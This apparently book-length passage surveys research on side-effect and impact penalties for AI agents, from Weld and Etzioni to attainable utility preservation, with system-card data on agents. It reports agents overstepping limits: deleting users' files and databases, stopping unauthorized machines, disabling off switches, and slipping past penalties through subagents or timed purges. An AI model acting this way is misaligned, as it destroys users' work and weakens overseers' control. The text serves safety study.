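An approval gate stops a harmful action after the agent has chosen it. Researchers have also looked for ways to make agents choose less harmful actions. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software agent that is told to bring a disk below 90 percent full and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has copied to tape.

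Weld and Etzioni proposed giving an agent two kinds of rule. A *dont-disturb* rule names a condition that the agent must never break, even if a user's order requires it. A *restore* rule names a condition that the agent may break while it works but should restore before it finishes. For example, an agent that unpacks old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards, unless the user's order requires leaving them unpacked.

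For the full disk, the dont-disturb rule requires every file to still exist or have a copy on tape. The agent checks each step against this rule before adding it to its plan. If it considers deleting "paper.tex" and finds no copy, it can look for another way to free space or archive the file before deleting it. Archiving protects the file in much the same way as quarantine, but the agent plans the copy itself instead of relying on a tool to make one.

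Dont-disturb rules forbid only new damage. If a rule requires certain files to stay private and one of them is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private. The agent can always satisfy every rule by doing nothing, so the rules can never contradict each other.

The planning method assumes that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result. An agent on a shared drive can't count on any of these. Somebody also has to think of each rule in advance, and a rule about documents won't protect photographs. Finally, some jobs require a certain amount of damage. Weld and Etzioni ask how many eggs an agent should break to make an omelette. It can't make one if a rule forbids breaking eggs, but without that rule it could break the whole box.

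### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Most later work on the problem uses *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, a program gives the agent a number called the reward, and over many attempts the agent learns to favour actions that lead to a higher total. The designer chooses what to reward and usually thinks mainly about the task. Suppose a robot gets 50 points for carrying a box across a room and loses one point for every step. If avoiding a vase would take two extra steps, the robot will walk through it, because damaging the vase doesn't affect its score.

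The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to do the same for spilled paint, scratched floors and everything else that might go wrong. *Impact regularization* subtracts points for changes in general:

*total reward* = *task reward* − *λ* × *deviation from the baseline*

The baseline is the state that the program compares with the agent's result, such as the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing. The deviation is a number that measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted from the reward for each unit of deviation.

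Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the examples of a vase and an omelette to argue that a penalty is more flexible than a ban. Suppose a broken vase or a few broken eggs count as a deviation of 0.5, and λ is 10, so the penalty for either is five points. Breaking the vase would save only two points, so the robot walks around it. If the omelette earns 50 points, the robot breaks the eggs and makes it.

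### Measuring what the agent can no longer do

The simplest way to measure deviation is to count the things that have changed, but this treats moving a vase much like breaking it. Another way is to check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This distinguishes moving a vase from breaking it, but every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, so once the agent has broken one vase, it can break 99 more without any further penalty.

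To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability*, which measures how many other states the agent can no longer reach:

*deviation* = (1 / *n*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

- *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline state.
- *x* stands for each possible state of the world in turn, *n* is the number of possible states, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.
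- *R*(*s*, *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. If the quickest route takes 10 steps, *R* is *γ* multiplied by itself 10 times, where *γ* (gamma) is a number such as 0.99. That gives about 0.90. If there is no route, *R* is 0. Setting *γ* to 1 ignores distance and asks only whether the agent can get there at all.
- max(…, 0) counts losses of reachability and ignores gains.

A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. Suppose *γ* is 1 and the baseline is the state with both vases whole, from which the agent can reach all four states. After the agent breaks one vase, it can reach only two states, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the deviation is 3/4, or 0.75. If the agent moves a vase and can move it back, it can still reach every state it could before, so there is no penalty.

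One weakness of the penalty is that it hardly distinguishes ten broken vases from a hundred. By the same arithmetic, breaking *k* vases gives a deviation of 1 − 1/2^*k*, however many the room holds. The second vase adds 0.25, but the tenth adds only about 0.001.

*Attainable utility preservation* measures lost abilities in terms of goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. It doesn't have to pursue these goals, but it pays for changing how well it could:

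*penalty* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*total reward* = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × *penalty* / *scale*

- *s* is the current state, *a* is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ means doing nothing.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for that action. (This *R* has nothing to do with reachability.)
- *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total the agent could earn for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal as well as possible.
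- The vertical bars turn losses and gains alike into positive numbers, and Σ adds them up over all the auxiliary goals.
- *scale* is the sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), the total the agent could earn for these goals after doing nothing for a step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty comparable between situations.

Suppose a factory robot could save time by knocking over a can of paint. Its auxiliary goals are to keep the floor clean, stack boxes and paint panels. If it does nothing, it could earn 10, 6 and 4 points for them. After the spill, it could earn 2, 6 and 1. The changes are 8, 0 and 3, which add up to 11, and dividing by 20 gives 0.55. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty for the spill is 0.37 points. That is more than a third of the one point they gave for finishing a task.

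Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses because a robot might hide from engineers who are about to switch it off. Hiding preserves the robot's ability to pursue every goal, which is a large gain compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. The disadvantage is that a more capable robot might be more useful, and, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to improve things.

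The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in one test. Their explanation is that breaking something interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals tends to protect the important ones too. Holding a file before deleting it has quasi-option value for much the same reason.

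### A vase on a conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the measure. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. The vase was whole then, so the agent can take it off the belt and leave it on the floor without much penalty. But suppose the belt carries sushi to a customer in a restaurant. When the customer eats the sushi, the world changes irreversibly, and the agent is penalized. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. Stopping changes that other people or natural processes would make is called *interference*.

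The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to take it. But the vase would have broken, so a whole vase now counts as a deviation. Suppose the agent loses one point for every step that the vase stays whole, and 15 steps remain. An agent that collects the 50 points and leaves the vase on the floor finishes with 35. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks four steps later, it finishes with 46. Undoing the good that the task did in this way is called *offsetting*.

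The *stepwise-inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in its latest step only. The agent receives a penalty for taking the vase off the belt, at the moment it earns the reward. After that, the vase would stay on the floor if the agent did nothing, so leaving it there brings no further penalty.

This baseline works only if the program predicts the delayed effects of each action. One step after the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, so little seems to have changed. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the latest step. The program therefore simulates two futures for each action, called *inaction rollouts*. In one, the agent acts and then stops, and in the other, it stops immediately. The program penalizes the agent for the difference between them.

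Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. With relative reachability and *γ* at 0.99, the results were as follows:

| Baseline | Vase about to break | Sushi on its way to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent saves the vase | Agent takes the sushi |
| Inaction | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back | Agent leaves the sushi alone |
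| Stepwise inaction | Agent saves the vase | Agent leaves the sushi alone |

When *γ* was 1, the inaction baseline also worked. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset.

In another gridworld, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route wedged the box permanently in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. Neither push was fully reversible, so a penalty based on getting back to the baseline penalized both equally, and the agent took the short route. Penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility both made the agent take the longer route.

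These results show what the penalties can do at well-chosen strengths. For each penalty and each room, the experimenters tried eight strengths and kept the one that performed best by a standard that included safety. A designer would need to measure side effects directly to choose a strength this way.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. With their full method, the agent passed every test. It didn't wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. An agent penalized using relative reachability with the inaction baseline disabled its off switch and put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty wedged the crate in a corner, bumped into the person, and disabled its off switch.

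The paper also tests changes to one part of its method at a time. The agent blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, put the vase back when the baseline was inaction, and disabled the off switch when it was penalized only for losses. This is good evidence that the design choices caused the differences, at least in rooms built to reveal them. But the agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead, and a version that learned without such a model disabled its off switch.

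### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

In 2020, Krakovna and several of the same colleagues derived a similar method from a simpler idea, that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a bonus to the task reward:

*bonus* = *β* × *D* × Σ *F*ᵢ × *V*ᵢ(*s*)

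- *β* (beta) is how much future tasks count compared with the current one.
- *D* is 1 once the current task is over, and 1 − *γ* before then.
- *F*ᵢ is the chance that task *i* comes next. They treat every possible task as equally likely.
- *V*ᵢ(*s*) is how well placed the agent is for task *i*. If the task would take *n* steps from state *s*, this is *γ* multiplied by itself *n* times, and if the task has become impossible, it is 0.

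Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and a future task is to put flowers in a vase two steps away. The agent's position is worth 0.81 for that task. Its value falls to 0.59 if the agent moves the vase so that the task takes five steps, and to 0 if the agent breaks the vase.

On its own, this bonus encourages interference, because an agent that takes the sushi away from the customer can still do future tasks with it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent, which does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The bonus depends on whichever agent would take longer. If the customer eats the sushi by default, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the first agent gets no bonus for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, where the method creates the same incentives as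 relative reachability.

They compared this with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The simpler bonus kept the agent from breaking a vase it could walk around, but it failed in puzzles where the agent had to collect coins. Picking up a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost the bonus as soon as it collected one and had no further reason to be careful with the boxes in its way.

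An exact version of the future-task method avoided every side effect in the rooms it could handle, but it ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version using a neural network caused about one side effect per attempt in that puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. The puzzle was still much smaller than an office network.

### From small rooms to SafeLife

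All these methods are seriously hard to scale to large environments. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, and a building with 1,000 breakable objects has more possible states than there are atoms in the universe. Attainable utility preservation needs only an estimate for each auxiliary goal, so it has a better chance of scaling.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested this with SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds from Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns have no effect on its reward, so any damage to them counts as a side effect. The damage can spread, because a cell's death affects its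 neighbours.

There were too many states to assign random rewards to each one, as the earlier experiments had done. Instead, the researchers trained a small neural network to compress the agent's view of the grid into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number high. They compared the penalized agent with one that used the same learning method, known as PPO, without a penalty:

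| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easier version | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects would always make an agent worse at its task. These results are evidence against this suspicion for agents still imperfect at the task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn, which might not carry over to other tasks.

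A simple penalty that counted changed cells did as well or better at preventing side effects in the three tasks where nothing appeared at random, though the agent earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, that agent wandered around and usually earned nothing. It was penalized for changes it hadn't made, much like the agent in the sushi restaurant.

The main tests used the same worlds in which the agents had trained. In further tests with up to an unlimited supply of new worlds, side effects tended to increase, but agents with any version of the penalty still caused fewer than agents without one. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one. This surprised the researchers, since extra goals had helped in the gridworlds, and they could not fully explain it.

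Researchers also tested other methods on SafeLife, including *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020). But three years after Turner's results, *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), still found many problems in defining low impact and in building low-impact agents.

### Learning what can be undone

An impact penalty shapes how an agent behaves once it has learned, but the agent can still do a lot of damage while it is learning. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues address this by training an agent to return to its starting conditions as well as to do its task. The agent doesn't take an action if it estimates that doing so would make returning too unlikely. A robot that learns to stack blocks this way can also learn to unstack them, so nobody has to reset the blocks between attempts.

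Learned resets suit practice runs, where returning to the starting conditions is useful. They are less suited to finished work, because an agent that must always be able to return to the start can't do tasks that require irreversible changes, such as making an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues show that a reward for reversibility is a special case of the future-task bonus in which the only future task is to restore the starting state.

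In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues tried to learn reversibility from the order of events by training a model to judge which of two observations came first. A change is probably irreversible if one observation always comes first, as a whole vase does before a broken one, and probably reversible if both orders are about equally common, as with a door that opens and closes. This method doesn't need a list of states or human labels. It could mislead an office agent, though, because if a company has never needed its backups, its records would make deletion look irreversible even though the files could be restored.

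### Choosing the baseline, the measure and λ

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that every part of the penalty is hard to choose well. The usual baseline is doing nothing, which isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car crashes, and almost anything else looks harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. An agent that keeps a busy server running has the same problem, because the server might fail without it.

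In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, since an agent doesn't cause harm that would have happened anyway. This is a fair way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't protect the car seats. A designer can use a safer default, such as staying in the lane, but has to work one out for each job.

Offsetting can also be useful. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the front door stays open. The stepwise-inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close it, because the comparison is with a house whose door was never opened. But this baseline also leads the agent to put the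 rescued vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline for this reason. A designer could prevent harmful offsetting by continuing to reward the agent as long as the rescued vase stays whole. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a large enough reward could make it ignore other damage. They would prefer an agent that can distinguish the consequences of its task from the means it used. The agent should leave the vase saved, since that was the purpose of the first job, but close the door again, since opening it was only a means to the second.

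Weld and Etzioni's restore rules already make this distinction. A rule that doors should end up closed applies unless the order requires an open door, and no rule about vases can override an order to save one. But somebody has to write each rule. That may be acceptable for an office agent, which mostly needs to undo a short list of things, such as temporary permissions, test accounts and uncompressed files.

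The measure of deviation has a different problem. It counts harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one process produces 10 kilograms of poison and another produces 30 kilograms of oxygen, the process that makes poison gets the smaller penalty. Changing λ doesn't help, because the agent still prefers the poison when λ is low and shuts down the plant when λ is high.

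The designer could give poison more weight than oxygen, but would then have to list what matters, which the penalty was supposed to avoid. Naiff and Goel think that people could teach an agent which changes are large more easily than which are good. They point out that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, though not on whether it was right. Where people disagree about impact, the agent could treat an action as high-impact if anyone does. This seems promising for agents that work with files and email, since most people would agree that emailing 4,000 customers has a larger impact than saving a draft. But it wouldn't stop the plant from preferring a small amount of poison.

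Inaction rollouts can also misjudge a job that takes several steps, because they simulate the agent acting once and then stopping forever. Lindner and colleagues note that when an agent considers jumping, the rollout can't include its landing. Similarly, an agent that takes a server offline for a ten-minute upgrade would be penalized as if the server never came back. The researchers suggest simulating what the agent plans to do next. The penalty then depends on how reliable the plan is, so an agent that is too confident about the upgrade would be penalized too little.

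In a world where small causes have large effects, nearly every action leads to a very different future. If the agent can predict these differences in detail, it incurs a large penalty for every action and stops acting. Lindner and colleagues favour Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of exact futures. An agent that walks across a room may change next month's weather, but it doesn't make a storm more likely. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this method.

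Designers usually set the strength of the penalty, λ, by trial and error. They can start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does its job. A gridworld from Turner and colleagues shows why a high value stops the agent. Reaching the goal ended the attempt, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and received the largest possible penalty, which was λ. The goal was worth one point, so the agent never went there when λ was above 1.

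Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of penalty weights may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In SafeLife, the range was reasonably wide. The agent worked well at 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. But a wrong guess in SafeLife destroyed only some green cells, while someone tuning an agent on a company's live systems would discover a bad value from the damage it did. Lindner and colleagues also suggest a safer use of the measure, in which the agent asks a person when the penalty is high, so that the measure works as an approval gate.

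### Whose abilities count

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what its user can do. A reachability penalty based on Claude's abilities would probably have treated William Baude's deleted syllabus as lost, even though Baude could restore it. The opposite error is more dangerous. If an agent moved the syllabus to a folder that only the agent could open, the penalty would be almost zero because the agent could still put the file back, but Baude would have lost it.

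An agent can also get around a limit on its own abilities by creating another agent. Naiff and Goel describe Armstrong's argument that a penalty for gaining power doesn't cover what an independent second agent can do. A penalty for losing abilities is harder to avoid this way, because the first agent still loses them. This workaround matters more now that agents routinely start other agents to share the work. Measuring the state of the files would avoid the problem, because it doesn't matter which agent changed them.

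### Penalties for language-model agents

A language-model agent with access to email and cloud servers has no list of possible states and no table of how well it could pursue each goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation by replacing those estimates with scores from other models, called overseers. The penalty applies when the agent chooses an action, so nobody has to retrain the agent. It picks the action with the highest value of

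*U*(*a*) − *λ* × Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

Here *U*(*a*) is the agent's estimate of how useful action *a* is, *q*ᵢ(*a*) is the score that overseer *i* gives it, and *a*₀ is a cautious default, such as asking the user.

Suppose an agent has written an announcement. The agent rates sending it to all 4,000 customers at 9, sending it to ten of them as a test at 7, and saving it as a draft, the default, at 3. The overseers' scores for the full mailing differ from their scores for the draft by a total of 8, and their scores for the test differ from those for the draft by a total of 2. With λ at 0, the agent sends the announcement to everyone. With λ at 0.5, the full mailing is worth 5 and the test is worth 6, so the agent sends the test. With λ at 3, it saves the draft.

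The designer doesn't choose λ directly, but sets a target for how often harm may occur. After each action, the program finds out whether the action did harm and adjusts λ:

*new λ* = *λ* + *η* × (*harm* − *target*)

The parameter *η* (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. If *η* is 0.1 and the target is 10 percent, each harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which keeps the rate near one in ten. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate won't exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets, as long as the default is always harmless and the overseers' scores for every other action differ from those for the default.

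They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. In one game, ten runs of 100 steps gave these averages:

| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |
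| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15 percent target, the penalty cut violations by about 40 percent with no clear loss of reward, but at the 5 percent target, the agent gave up much of the reward it could have earned. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which options were violations, so these rates would omit any kind of harm it overlooks. Overman and Bayati also used the method to limit a coding agent that had been instructed to plant security flaws, and the rate of flawed code again stayed close to the target.

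This partly answers Lindner and colleagues. λ no longer depends on a designer's guess, and an office agent usually has a better default than a self-driving car because it can ask somebody. But λ rises only after something has gone wrong. If an agent files emails in the wrong folders, the program can learn from the first few mistakes and the user can move the emails back. If it deletes the only copy of a database, making the agent more cautious the next day won't restore the data. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. The method also works only if harm is discovered reasonably soon, and a user may not notice for months that a file is gone.

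Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a different approach to λ. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals in strict order, with the task last. The other four are deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, and having a low impact, which Nayebi measures with a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs. The strict order prevents the task reward from outweighing the penalty, which a large enough reward can always do when the two are combined in a single score.

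A strict order makes the measure of impact even more important. If moving a file counts as slightly more impact than doing nothing, an agent that puts low impact first would never move one, however useful that would be. The measure therefore has to exclude ordinary changes but count harmful ones. Nayebi accepts that the designer still has to train accurate measures for the separate goals, and that an agent could exploit errors in those measures.

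## Safeguards in the tools, the reward and the model's training compared

An impact penalty is meant to cover every kind of side effect, but developers can also train a model to avoid particular kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on a new version of its programming agent, gives an early example. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to destroy data when a user edited files while the agent was working. An agent that finds changes it didn't make may mistake them for errors and reset the files.

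OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. This method doesn't need a baseline or a list of possible states, but somebody has to think of the situation in advance.

OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. A perfect score is 1.

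| Model | Published | Avoidance score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 |

The December score is from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and the blogger thezvi quotes the February score in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which trained with the simulated user, scored only five points above GPT-5.1-Codex. The largest jump came in February, when OpenAI also added instructions for the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

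In July, OpenAI dropped the extra cautious instructions and relied on training, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The score fell by five points. The instructions may therefore account for part of the February gain, though the models differ in other ways and the test may have changed too. In *GPT-5.6*, the same blogger, thezvi, called the drop "a scary place to see performance going backwards" but welcomed the move from instructions to training. The move makes sense because instructions that come with Codex don't protect people who use the same model in another program.

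A model can avoid destroying data by doing very little, so in July OpenAI also reported a stricter score, which counts a run only if the agent preserves the data and completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44. GPT-5.5 left the data alone but failed the task in 44 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for Sol. The tasks are deliberately hard, with data placed where a careless agent will overwrite it, so Sol's 0.83 doesn't mean that it destroys data in one of every six ordinary jobs.

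### Deletions that the training didn't prevent

By 20 July 2026, several users had reported that Sol deleted things it should have left alone. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer lost nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a live database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had requested. Neither case looks much like the training, in which a user edited the files the agent was working on.

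Vaughan adds that all the reported deletions happened in full-access mode, and none happened behind Codex's sandbox or approval prompts. By default, the sandbox limits file edits to the project folder and blocks network access. This pattern supports building limits into the tools, but it isn't a controlled comparison. People who turn the sandbox off may also give the agent riskier jobs. The sandbox also doesn't stop the agent from deleting files inside the project.

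OpenAI found a similar mistake when its own staff used Sol. A user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines, which OpenAI's account numbers 1 to 3. When Sol couldn't find those names in one place, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

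The next generation did better. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales programs. The instructions were ambiguous and many items looked alike, but every task had a safe route to completion. OpenAI ran the test with and without a *confirmation policy*, which tells the agent when it must get the user's approval:

| Harmful outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
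|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Instructions alone reduced Sol's destructive actions to zero, and Astra didn't need the instructions. Most of the remaining failures were payments, leaks and messages, which a trash folder can't reverse.

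A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. An agent that destroys something in 1 percent of jobs has about a one in 20 chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If it then cleans up 1,000 drives a year, it will damage about ten of them.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when Claude works on its own. Waiting for a person's input is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. Because waiting slows the work, Anthropic also suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible so that it can keep working in the meantime.

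This guidance doesn't always work. Anthropic found in tests that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was overstepping. The PocketOS agent could likewise quote the rule it had broken. If models do know when they are overstepping, teaching them which actions are off limits solves only part of the problem, because they also have to act on what they know. Vaughan's *SABER* (2026), an account of a safety test for coding agents, reports that the agents rarely gave a justified refusal before carrying out an unsafe operation.

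### Freeing space on a shared drive

Suppose an agent has to free 200 gigabytes on a company's shared drive. It finds a folder of that size called "old-shoot", which nobody has opened for two years. The folder contains the only copy of some film footage.

With a safeguard in the tools, the agent's delete command moves the folder to a second disk, and only an administrator can purge it. The command does this even if the agent believes the footage is worthless.

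A trained model may have an ordinary delete command but has learned to look inside the folder, check for another copy and perhaps ask the owner before deleting it. If the model skips these steps, no other safeguard protects the footage.

An agent with an impact penalty compares its options by number. The folder can be in place (F), held on the second disk (H) or gone (G). The agent can get from F or H to either of the other two states in one step, and from G it can't get anywhere. With a discount of 0.9 per step, Krakovna and colleagues' measure of how easily the agent can reach each state gives these values:

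| Starting from | Reaching F | Reaching H | Reaching G |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, in place | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H, held | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| G, gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is F, where the folder would be if the agent did nothing. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with the first row, ignoring any gains:

- Holding the folder makes F slightly harder to reach, for a loss of 0.1. Nothing else gets harder. The penalty is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.03.
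- Deleting it puts F out of reach, for a loss of 1, and H as well, for a loss of 0.9. The penalty is 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63.

Suppose the agent earns 10 points for freeing the space and one more if it deletes the folder, since deleting is quicker than copying. If λ, the strength of the penalty, is 5, holding the folder is worth 10 − 0.17 = 9.83 points and deleting it is worth 11 − 3.17 = 7.83, so the agent holds it without needing a rule about film footage. It would do the same for any λ between about 1.7 and 300, so the designer doesn't have to set λ precisely.

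### A trash folder on the same disk

Many trash folders are on the same disk as the files moved into them. Moving the footage there frees no space, so the agent gets no reward for it. At λ = 5, holding is now worth −0.17 points, doing nothing is worth 0 and deleting is still worth 7.83, so the agent deletes the footage. Above a λ of about 17, it does nothing and the drive stays full. A sensible employee would look for another disk or ask which folders can be deleted, but no value of λ will make the agent do either unless the designer has included those options.

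The penalty can still help the agent choose between folders. Suppose there is also a 200-gigabyte folder of temporary files, which a program could recreate in five steps. After deleting it, the agent can reach F with a value of 0.59 and H, one step further on, with a value of 0.53. The losses are 0.41 and 0.37, which give a penalty of 0.26. With λ at 20, deleting the temporary files is worth 5.8 points and deleting the footage is worth −1.7, so the agent deletes only the temporary files.

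The safeguard in the tools protects the footage here, but the job fails because the drive is still full. When the agent detects this, its obvious next step is to empty the trash, unless the company has withheld that permission. A well-trained model has an advantage because it can work out why no space was freed and explain the problem to the user.

### A purge on a timer

Now suppose the second disk purges held folders automatically, so H turns into G without any further action by the agent. A program that compares the world only one step after each action still gives holding a penalty of 0.03. The purge adds no penalty, because by then it would happen even if the agent did nothing. The agent can therefore destroy the footage for almost no penalty by holding it and waiting.

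Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by averaging over an inaction rollout, the simulated future in which the agent stops acting. The first moment has a weight of 0.1, and each later moment has 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If the purge comes after ten steps, the moments when the folder is held have a total weight of 0.65, and those when it is gone have 0.35. The average value for reaching F is 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.59, a loss of 0.41 from the original 1. For H it is 0.65, a loss of 0.25 from the original 0.9. The losses add up to 0.66, and dividing by 3 gives a penalty of 0.22.

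| When the purge happens | Penalty for holding |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.03 |
| After 30 steps | 0.05 |
| After 10 steps | 0.22 |
| After 2 steps | 0.51 |
| At once, the same as deletion | 0.63 |

These numbers are in a sensible order, but they depend on how long a step is. If a step is a day, a 30-day window gets nearly the same penalty as keeping the folder forever. If a step is a month, the purge comes after one step and the penalty is 0.57, almost as high as for immediate deletion. Neither penalty is right in general, because the footage is safe only if somebody notices it is missing before the purge. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that this leaves out anything that happens afterwards.

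The timer is easier to handle in the tools, since the people who run the disk set the purge date and can include it in the reply to the agent. If the reply contains only the word "archived", even a careful model may tell the owner that the footage is safe.

### Emailing the files

The agent might also free space by emailing documents, including a list of salaries, to the team and deleting them from the drive. If the program tracks only whether the message is in the sent folder, there are two states, and the agent can move between them in one step. The penalty for sending is 0.1 / 2, or 0.05, so the email looks about as reversible as moving a folder.

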